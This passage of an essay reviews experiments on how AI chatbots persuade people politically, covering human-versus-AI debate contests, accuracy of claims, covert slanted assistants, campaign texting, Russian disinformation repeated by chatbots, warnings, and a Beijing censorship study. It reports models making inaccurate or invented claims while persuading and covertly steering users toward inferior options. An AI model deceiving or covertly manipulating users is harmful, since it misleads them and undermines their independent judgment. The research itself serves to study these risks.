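The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Grok 4 again along with three newer models. All four tried to talk people out of their views on tuition or a $15 minimum wage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the answers of 18.7% of people, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error on these combined figures overlap, but the order was the same on both issues, and an older Claude model had also come first in August. A model refused to take a side in only one conversation, so the developers' safeguards did almost nothing to stop an operator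 from using these models for political persuasion on ordinary policy questions.

Chen and colleagues told half of the chatbots to use facts, an instruction that had worked well in Britain. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 people in a hundred to 11.0. Without the instruction, GPT-5 had often urged people to act, for example by calling their representative, and people tended to shift more in conversations with such appeals. The appeals may not have caused the larger shifts, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone who already seems to be changing their mind. But because a well-tested instruction failed on a newer model, results from one generation of assistants may not apply to the next.

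### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

A chatbot might only save money for a government that can already employ skilled people to argue its case. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing how well frontier models and people persuaded participants in live text chats about ten British policy questions. They did not tell participants whether the other party was a human or a machine.

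The human persuaders had strong incentives. One group was 87 top performers from a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues they expected to argue best and were paid for about eight hours of research. A third was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best in each of these groups could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

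| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave debaters eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by 1.0 point, which could have been chance. No individual persuader in these first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

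The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to about the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words and taken 95 seconds. Under these limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Its lead therefore came from giving the reader much more text in the time available, not from a rhetorical trick that world champions had missed.

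An assistant has this sort of advantage over a human opponent but not over another assistant, which can write just as fast. If citizens could consult rival assistants, the government's would have no special advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence might then pass to whoever decides which positions the models will argue for, which under a licensing law could be the state.

The debaters and canvassers were also more used to speaking than writing, and the researchers had disabled pasting, so nobody could use prepared answers. All of the persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. We therefore cannot infer from these experiments how a chatbot would fare against someone a person has trusted for years, such as a brother-in-law who says the election was rigged.

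### Information, true and false

The researchers think the AI's speed mattered because it let the AI make more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. In the 2025 experiments, instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, and each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points of opinion change.

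The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than those figures suggest. The speed limit cut the number of words as well as the number of claims, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Coaching also raised the debaters' claims by only 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a total of four or five, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that was making 12. Chen and colleagues rated conversations for their use of named sources and numbers and found no link with persuasion. Long, quick replies clearly persuade people, but it remains uncertain how much of this is due to the facts in them.

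If factual claims help a chatbot persuade, they do not seem to need to be true. In the 2025 experiments, a version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered the accurate share of its claims from 78 to 62 percent. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

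To test whether lying makes a chatbot more persuasive, the researchers told one model to make things up. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce many claims probably runs out of true ones.

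Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with human persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the other side had lied. People who heard false claims also felt they had learned as much as those who did not.

For a state-controlled assistant, this means that lying doesn't make it more persuasive but carries little immediate penalty. A government with a decent record could have its assistant recite true, favourable statistics, while one with a bad record could have it invent them, at least on subjects like trade policy that people cannot check against their own lives. The participants had only a few minutes and no particular reason to look anything up, so the penalty might be larger for an assistant that people use every day and occasionally catch lying.

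Instructing a model to tell the truth only partly prevents it from misleading people. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), commented on experiments with voters and noted that models spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", according to Nature Asia (2025). The models have more information about some subjects than others. An assistant that never said anything false could also mislead people by omitting relevant facts.

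### Candidates, conspiracies and the right to rule

Most people have not thought hard about tuition rules or rail fares, so a few new facts can change their minds. The choice of issues also made persuasion easier. In the first of the 2025 experiments, the researchers chose issues with moderate public support, which left opinions room to move in either direction. In the later study, the debaters chose the issues on which they expected to do well. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

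In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. According to Science News, people moved towards the candidate they had liked less, even in the contest between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, which suggests that strong loyalties do not make people immune to persuasion.

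The participants in this study knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The theory of Bayesian persuasion left open whether people discount what a biased source tells them. They clearly do not discount it completely. But knowing that a chatbot supports a candidate is different from knowing that the secret police have approved its answers, and none of these experiments told people that a government controlled the chatbot.

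Conspiracy beliefs should be even harder to change, and they can be directly relevant to legitimacy, since someone who believes that officials faked the vote count will not think the winner has a right to rule. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with a chatbot weakened such beliefs. *Science* has since issued a warning about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public data. The researchers say the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size, and the journal is evaluating them.

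Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello's team, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, as evidence that AI can persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as abandon them. An assistant could therefore counter a false rumour of electoral fraud or spread one. It could also persuade people that a true report of fraud was a conspiracy theory, as a government that had rigged an election would probably want.

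The opinions measured in these experiments are still quite different from belief in a regime's right to rule. A voter who switches candidates will usually still accept the same constitution. The distinction is less clear in a one-party state, where rejecting the ruler comes close to rejecting the system, but every participant in these experiments lived in a democracy. They could answer the questionnaire without fear, and they had probably heard both sides of the argument before.

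That last difference might make a critical assistant more persuasive than a loyal one in an autocracy. If people change their minds when they learn something new, an assistant that repeats the government's case has little to teach citizens who have heard it since primary school. The opposition's case might be entirely new to them. But they may also have learned at school to distrust foreign criticism, and an experiment on British attitudes to policy cannot show which of these matters more.

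### How long the effects last

Belief in a government's right to rule matters for stability only if it lasts, so how quickly these effects fade matters as much as their initial size. In the first of the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the contest with human persuaders, the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

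The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and people who answer a survey ten months later may differ from those who do not. But the remaining effect helps rule out the objection, which applies to this whole line of research, that participants merely tell experimenters what they seem to want to hear. Participants who were doing that would have had little reason to continue for most of a year.

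Suppose, as in the invented example earlier, that 40 percent of a country's adults use an assistant and a quarter of those discuss politics with it. If everyone in that quarter has one conversation like those in the experiment, the national average would move by roughly 1.3 points (12.9 × 0.4 × 0.25) at first, but by the follow-up it would be only about 0.2 points from where it started. In the threshold model with a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 points was too small to start a cascade in any of the three populations.

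But people may talk to an assistant hundreds of times in those months. If each conversation added to the effect of the last, the total effect could stay near its original size or grow. It could equally level off quickly, because a second conversation about the same subject would contain fewer new facts. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future work, and it is probably the most important gap in the evidence on opinions.

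A short-lived effect can also be enough, depending on what the persuader needs. An assistant would have to keep renewing its effect to convince citizens for decades that the party should rule. But if the aim were to keep people at home during the week after a stolen election, or to encourage them to protest, the effect would need to last only that week.

### From opinion to action

Governments fall because of what people do, which changes in opinion predict poorly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions. The researchers counted only participants who opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, accepted emails from the campaign and finished signing. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment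 and 19.7 in another, compared with conversations about topics such as recycling.

One petition called for seats in parliament to match the way people vote. Beetham thought the way British elections turn votes into seats was losing legitimacy, and this petition came closer than anything else in these experiments to the rules by which a government holds power. The effects on signing were fairly consistent across the eight petitions in the first experiment, so there is no sign that people were much harder to persuade on this subject than on the treatment of pigs. However, petitioning to change an electoral system is a normal part of democratic politics, and few people who sign would deny that the present government has a right to rule.

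More unexpectedly, the chatbots that changed opinions the most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are very imprecise because they are based on so few points, and either is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. But the results for individual strategies support the same conclusion. Of the eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions the most and raised signing the least, though still by 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

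The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition before, but increased signing mostly among those who already supported it. These existing supporters needed few new arguments to sign.

In Kuran's model, the people who matter most before a revolution are those who already dislike the government but hide it. An assistant that criticises the regime might endanger it more by helping these people decide to act than by converting its supporters. Surveys of political opinion taken before and after people talk to the assistant would miss this effect. A state-controlled assistant could use the same methods to get loyal but passive citizens to attend a rally or report a neighbour.

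Results were similar when people were asked for money. In the last experiment of the contest with human persuaders, a chatbot and 18 canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the chatbot by about 21 pence. The chatbot again used facts, but about what a donation achieves rather than how serious the problem is. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers' nor the chatbot's earlier appeals had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

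Giving away part of a small bonus or typing an email address into a form requires little sacrifice. In threshold terms, these experiments show that a chatbot can persuade people who were almost ready to act to do something safe. A person who joins a demonstration in an autocracy may lose her job or go to prison, and none of these experiments tested whether a chatbot can persuade people to take that kind of risk.

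## Persuasion in everyday use and in election campaigns

Everyone who signed a petition or gave away part of a bonus in those experiments had agreed beforehand to have a conversation. Most people open an assistant for other reasons and never ask it to change their political views. Any influence it has on those views will probably come through covert slant in its ordinary answers.

### Slanted answers in the laboratory

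Early studies suggested that a language model's political lean could influence users even when it was unintended. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter, Shiyang Lai and colleagues had American voters discuss the presidential candidates with language models. Nobody had told the models to persuade, but they leaned towards the Democrat, and the voters' preferences shifted in that direction. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested deliberate bias by giving people a liberal, conservative or neutral assistant to consult while forming opinions on policies and dividing up a public budget. People with a biased assistant tended to move towards its lean, even when they supported the other party.

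*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) casts doubt on whether an unintended lean affects people's opinions. Instructing a model to argue for a side sharply increased its effect on opinions, but conversations in which the model only gave information had no detectable effect. The margin of error was narrow enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had planned to look for. This conflicts with Potter's result, perhaps because the two studies used different models and asked about different things. The conflict matters less for a state-controlled assistant, because the state would add a lean deliberately.

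Deliberate, hidden steering can have large effects on decisions that people have not thought much about. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues asked 233 people to rate four ways of dealing with an everyday problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or making up with a friend, before and after they consulted an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option increased the share of people who preferred it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. At least three quarters of the people who received this bad advice still called the adviser helpful. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the results.

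An assistant could probably steer some political choices fairly easily, such as a vote on an obscure local tax, because few people have firm opinions about them, just as few do about fitness trackers. Citizens have usually had years to decide what they think of their government, so a few slanted answers should change that opinion much less.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a covertly slanted chatbot in ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy, without disclosing it, whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups had an unmodified chatbot, but the third group then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried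 to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert slant shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 in 100 people changing their answer because of the slant and 21 in 100 because of the conversation.

An effect of 0.034 SD is probably too small to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size. If the groups were equally large, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of their averages would have a margin of error of about 0.085 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might reduce that to 0.05 SD. The slant may therefore have had no effect, or more than twice the estimated effect. Even then, one open conversation would have had about four times the effect of two months of hidden argument.

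The effect may have been small because the subject rarely came up. Few people ask a chatbot about any particular economic policy more than once or twice in two months. Alternatively, an argument mild enough to escape notice may also be too mild to persuade. If the subject rarely came up, a government could get a larger effect by slanting answers on every political subject, but this would help much less if hidden arguments are weak.

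The two results also imply that an openly persuasive chatbot would have to reach about 9 percent of the population (0.034 ÷ 0.36) to move the national average as far as a covertly slanted one that reached everyone. The yes-or-no question gives a figure closer to 5 percent (1 ÷ 21), but this estimate is less precise because the 1 is rounded.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. An authoritarian state, however, could require every pupil and civil servant to complete a civics lesson with the national assistant, which might easily reach 9 percent of adults. Nobody knows whether compulsory conversations would persuade people as well as the conversations with paid volunteers did in these experiments. Pupils could learn to type the expected answers.

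### From eight weeks to several years

If all 50 million adults in a country use the same assistant and it persuades 1 in 100 of them, it has persuaded 500,000 people. That could decide a close election, but it would do little for a dictator who is already popular and would not save one whom most people despise.

The effect could matter more for a regime close to collapse. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.034 SD is 0.85 points. In the threshold model with a bell curve, a full cascade required the average threshold to fall by 0.3 points in the most fragile of the three populations and by 3.6 points in the next. If each point of opinion lowered thresholds by a full point, which is a high estimate, an assistant slanted against the government would tip the first population into a full cascade and leave the second almost unchanged.

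People will use assistants for years, so it matters whether the effect builds up. Suppose every eight weeks of slanted answers add 1 percentage point to the government's support, and a share r of the accumulated change survives the next eight weeks. The total then approaches 1 ÷ (1 − r) percentage points. In the laboratory, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about two fifths of an overt conversation's effect survived for a month. If the loss continued at that rate, about 16 percent would survive for two months, and the total would never exceed 1.2 points. If 90 percent survived, the total would approach 10 points. If nothing faded, the assistant would add 6.5 points a year until there was no one left to persuade.

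The experiment cannot show which of these is closest to the truth, and it covered only one policy. Belief in a government's right to rule depends on many other beliefs, such as those about the economy, foreign enemies and whether elections are honest. An assistant with a slight bias on all of these subjects might have a larger combined effect than one with the same bias on a single subject. But users would also have more chances to notice the bias, and a user who caught the assistant misleading her about prices might stop believing it about elections.

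The participants could also read other news and argue with friends, whereas people in a heavily censored country would come across fewer rebuttals. The experimental chatbot argued against whatever each user already believed. A state would push everyone in the same direction, including supporters whose opinion of it has little room to improve, so it might shift average opinion less. But it would also want to keep those supporters from drifting away, and this experiment could not measure that effect.

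### How many people ask about politics

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users, or roughly 21 percent of all adults, search for information with them, according to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The share who ask about politics is presumably smaller, because people also search for other topics.

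In the earlier invented example, 10 percent of adults discussed politics with an assistant. The Pew figures are consistent with that share but don't confirm it.

Some of these people ask for more than facts. McQue reports that chatbots recommended candidates to voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026, and also got basic voting facts wrong. A voter who asks whom to support starts an overt conversation herself, so no campaign has to win her attention. If such conversations were as persuasive as the one in the eight-week experiment, 5 to 9 percent of adults would need to have one to match the total effect of covert slant applied to everyone. That is between a quarter and just under half of the Americans who use chatbots to look things up. But a short recommendation would probably persuade less than a long argument, so the share would have to be higher.

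People seem much less willing to talk about politics when somebody else suggests it. Only 73 out of 8,000 people (less than 1 percent) were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*.

### The price of a conversation

Campaigns have to pay for attention, so the cost of persuading one voter is the cost of getting a voter into a conversation divided by the share of such voters who change their minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates this cost and includes two experiments with 10,417 Americans. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that the published version puts the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $75 for a chatbot, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning.

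In the first of the two experiments, the chatbot and a video each raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points. At that rate, a cost of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter would mean $6 to $10 per conversation. Most of that presumably pays for the voter's attention, since generating a few hundred words costs almost nothing.

These estimates date from 2025, when chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. In the later experiment by Chen and colleagues, newer models persuaded about 50% more people than a video did. If attention still costs the same, the price per persuaded voter would now be about $32 to $50. However, cheap persuasion is useful to a campaign only if it can get large numbers of voters to chat.

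American campaigns tried to persuade voters with AI chatbots by text message in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. Campaigns give these bots approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The bots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what each voter cares about and sometimes try to change the voter's mind. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reported in July that people who work in political texting disagreed about how useful this would be. Some expected a revolution, while others thought that voters found campaign texts annoying and that AI would not change that.

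The only publicly known response rate supports the doubters. The essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 0.17 to 0.34 percent of all the voters targeted. Nine minutes was enough for persuasion in the laboratory, so the share who had a long enough conversation probably lies between these figures and 1.7 percent.

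The table combines this campaign's reach with the effects from the eight-week experiment, on the generous assumption that a text conversation persuades as well as the experiment's overt conversation did.

| Method | Share of people reached | Effect on each person (SD) | Effect on the average (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert slant, everyone uses the assistant | 100 percent | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Covert slant, half of adults use it | 50 percent | 0.034 | 0.017 |
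| Overt conversation with everyone who answers a text | 1.7 percent | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| Overt conversation with those who stay for an hour | 0.17 to 0.34 percent | 0.36 | about 0.001 |

Covert slant affected each person less than a tenth as much as an overt conversation did, but its effect on the population would be several times that of the texting campaign. A party that has to text strangers is therefore in a much weaker position than the operator of a popular assistant, even if both use the same model.

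Tadepalli also looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have outperformed the polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence about chatbots, because viewers cannot argue with an advertisement, even one made with AI. Polls also go wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error in the other direction could easily hide a one-point effect in the Republicans' favour. However, the results make it unlikely that AI advertising moved voters by anything close to the 10 or so points seen in chatbot experiments.

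### Influence operations

Foreign governments have also tried to persuade people with AI and have mostly failed to find an audience. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on covert operations that had used ChatGPT, in which OpenAI rated five operations on a six-point scale of how far they had spread to real audiences. None scored above 2. Many of the operations he looked at used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, because nobody else was replying. OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and the ones it misses may be better. But a campaign that had changed the views of millions would have needed a large audience, which is difficult to hide.

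Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes a more successful case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, somebody posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day, before the social network X suspended the account.

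The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to users who asked about it, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. Brandt attributes this to a data void, the period when a false claim is online but reliable reports about it are not. She thinks a chatbot's answer gives such a claim more authority than a social media post could. It isn't clear, however, that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots.

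Nobody has shown how many people asked a chatbot this question, or whether any of them voted differently as a result. But the Russian group put a claim online and two American companies' chatbots repeated it for a few hours, so the group did not need to persuade voters to talk to it directly. A government that wanted to discredit protesters at the start of an uprising could use the same method at home, where it could also delay reliable reports.

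### Whether assistants already have people's attention

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether its purpose is good or bad. Tadepalli similarly argues that people in experiments volunteer their attention, may not feel strongly about the subject and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source, whereas a canvasser has to get someone's attention before they close the door.

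Both arguments are convincing for campaigns and foreign trolls, which have to interrupt people who are doing something else, but less so for the operator of an assistant that people already open several times a day. The Huxiu commentary notes that if AI became the single entrance to search, shopping and political information, even a small effect per conversation could give the company behind it great power. It adds that people had similar fears about each earlier communication technology and that the effects were often smaller than feared.

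An assistant has its users' attention mainly for the subjects they bring to it. Someone who wants help with a tax form will not enjoy being told about the finance ministry's achievements. She may switch to another assistant if there is one, and otherwise she can skip that part of the answer, as people have long skipped the front pages of party newspapers.

The eight-week experiment is the best available test of this reply to Simon and Tadepalli. Its chatbot had access to users throughout and still shifted only about 1 person in a hundred, so having users' attention is not enough to shift many of them. However, the chatbot waited for politics to come up. An assistant could raise the subject itself, for example in a morning news summary or by suggesting a question the user might ask next. A summary would reach people who never ask about politics, and it would look like a service rather than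 an argument. No experiment has measured the effect of doing this for months, and a state with its own assistant would find this method the easiest to use.

### Warnings and dislike of AI persuasion

People can resist an assistant better if they know it may be trying to influence them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning before a political conversation. It explained that language models can sound confident while presenting information selectively, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

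The two experiments combined suggest that the warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. Their overall trust in AI did not fall significantly, so they seem to have become more careful about this conversation rather than about AI in general.

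The 48 percent figure is a share of the total change between the two questionnaires, and persuasion may not have caused all of it. The chatbot usually argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer often give a more moderate one the second time, whatever happens in between. A warning cannot prevent that shift, so the warning may have removed more than half of the actual persuasion. But people who have just read a warning about manipulation may also be reluctant to admit that they changed their minds.

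Warnings may not work as well on beliefs about facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Their belief fell by about 11 points on average without a warning, and by 9.1 points when researchers told them beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. The difference of about 1.8 points could easily be due to chance. But the margin of error is wide enough that the warning could also have reduced the AI's effect by about 6 points, which would be as large as the reduction Orchinik and Rand found.

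Knowing that they are dealing with an AI seems to make little difference to how much people are persuaded. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human, and there was still no clear difference five weeks later. Hedrih (2026) reports a similar result for written messages in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, most participants believed the label on the message, but it did not change how much the message persuaded them.

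A law that requires assistants to identify themselves as AI would therefore do little to counter persuasion by a state. Warning people about the possible motives behind an assistant looks more promising, but a government will not put that warning on its own assistant. Exiled journalists or a foreign broadcaster could deliver it, but their audience might hear it only once, weeks before a conversation, rather than see it on screen during the conversation. Nobody has tested whether the warning would still work after such a delay. Many citizens of autocracies may already assume that their government is behind what they read, in which case a warning would add less.

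People also dislike being the target of AI persuasion. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain a description of a campaign's approach. The approach came from either a human or a chatbot, and its stated aim was either to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people found an openly persuasive approach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. They judged a chatbot more harshly than a human on the same points.

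The chatbot did not make people clearly less willing to take part in the conversation, but it did make them more inclined to avoid future contact with campaigns. They were judging only a description, and a real conversation might have changed their opinion, since people in the persuasion experiments usually kept talking well beyond the required minimum.

If a government uses an assistant to persuade people openly, the damage to trust could cancel out some of what it gains. An assistant that argued for the ruling party might win people over on pensions while making them trust the party less. Slanting the assistant's answers secretly avoids this damage as long as nobody finds out. But if somebody leaked the assistant's instructions, everyone would learn at once that the government had been misleading them, and they would know that everyone else had learned it too.

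## The Beijing experiment with an uncensored internet

In a censored country, an assistant could tell people about events that their own media never report. The closest test of what that might do came years before ChatGPT. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing a free way around China's internet censorship and tracked them for 18 months.

China blocks foreign websites with a filtering system known as the Great Firewall. At the time of the experiment, it blocked Google, Facebook, YouTube and nine of the world's 20 most popular news sites. People could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends encrypted traffic through a server abroad. Some VPNs were free and others cost up to $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated their use when the experiment began. Even so, only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly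 paid for one. Either the firewall was keeping the others from reaching the blocked sites, or they had little interest in those sites.

### How the experiment worked

In November 2015, 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities completed a first survey, according to the longer 2018 draft of the paper. Of these, 331 already used a tool to get around the firewall, and the researchers followed them for comparison. They randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups: 313 got free access to a VPN, 328 got encouragement to read foreign news, 650 got both, and 185 got neither.

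The VPN was one of the best available. It took less than a minute to set up and then ran automatically. The researchers measured browsing from its logs, which recorded about 1.5 billion clicks on websites hosted abroad. Students knew about the logging, but it doesn't seem to have inhibited them much, since 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women used the VPN to visit a pornographic site at least once. The researchers could not see what students searched for on Google or watched on YouTube, because those sites encrypt their traffic.

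The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and pointed out that these sites often covered sensitive events differently from Chinese media. For the next two, they received four quizzes and earned $2.50 for each correct answer. One question was what share of China's groundwater was polluted. The answers were on the front page of the Chinese-language edition of the *New York Times*, so students with a VPN could find them in a couple of minutes.

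Students who got the same encouragement material but no VPN could not open the blocked sites, and their opinions hardly differed from those of students who got neither. This makes it unlikely that students changed their answers just because the researchers seemed to approve of foreign news.

### Free access without encouragement

Only 55 percent of the students who got the VPN alone ever activated it, while 86 percent of those who won a free subscription to Youku, a Chinese video service, activated theirs within a week.

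Those who kept using the VPN spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including about 18 on Google and its related services and 9 on YouTube. They spent almost no time on foreign news, and fewer than 5 percent regularly visited foreign news sites. The logs contain no sign that they gradually discovered these sites over the following months.

### Why a temporary push had a lasting effect

The quizzes got students with a VPN to read foreign news, but the newsletters did not. Students who had activated the VPN read the *New York Times* for 5.6 minutes a week while the quizzes were running, and they kept reading it after the payments stopped. Among all students who received a VPN, including those who never used it, those who had been through the encouragement read the paper for 3.4 minutes a week more than the others, or about three hours over the following year. Paying subscribers in the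 United States spent only 12.9 minutes a week on the paper's website.

The students read more when there was more censored news. Their reading time more than doubled in April 2016, when the Panama Papers, a leak about the offshore companies of politicians and their relatives, came out. In the week of the Cultural Revolution's 50th anniversary, they spent 9 minutes on the newspaper, compared with about 2 for students who had only received access, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). They also began to spend more time on Wikipedia, which nobody had paid them to visit.

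At the end of the experiment, the researchers offered the students a chance to renew the VPN at their own expense. About 23 percent of those who had received both access and encouragement paid to renew. The share rises to 52 percent when it includes those who said they would buy a different tool.

Chen and Yang explain this with a model in which students learn how valuable a news source is only by reading it. Suppose a student gets 5 units of value a day from domestic news. Foreign news would give her 10 on days when it carried an important story missing from domestic news, and 2 on other days. If she thinks such stories appear on 30 percent of days, she expects foreign news to be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so she stays with domestic news even if foreign news is free. Because she never reads foreign news, she never finds out that the true figure is 60 percent and that foreign news is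 worth 6.8 to her. (The full model also counts the value of trying a source to learn about it, so she stays with domestic news only if she is fairly confident in her low estimate.) If somebody pays her to read foreign news for two months, she learns its value and keeps reading after the payments stop.

The model also helps distinguish this explanation from two others. If cost had been the obstacle, free access alone would have increased reading, but it did not. If students had known the value of foreign news and found it low, they would have stopped reading when the payments ended. Instead, they kept reading.

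The students' beliefs changed as the model predicts: those who read the newspaper came to trust foreign media more and thought it added more to what they could learn at home. However, reading may simply have become a habit. The researchers tested one version of this idea by telling only some students when their free access would end. People who expect to lose access should avoid forming a habit they would later have to pay for, but the warning had no visible effect. The researchers acknowledge that this is a weak test, because students who never planned to pay for a VPN had no future cost to avoid.

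### How far readers changed their minds

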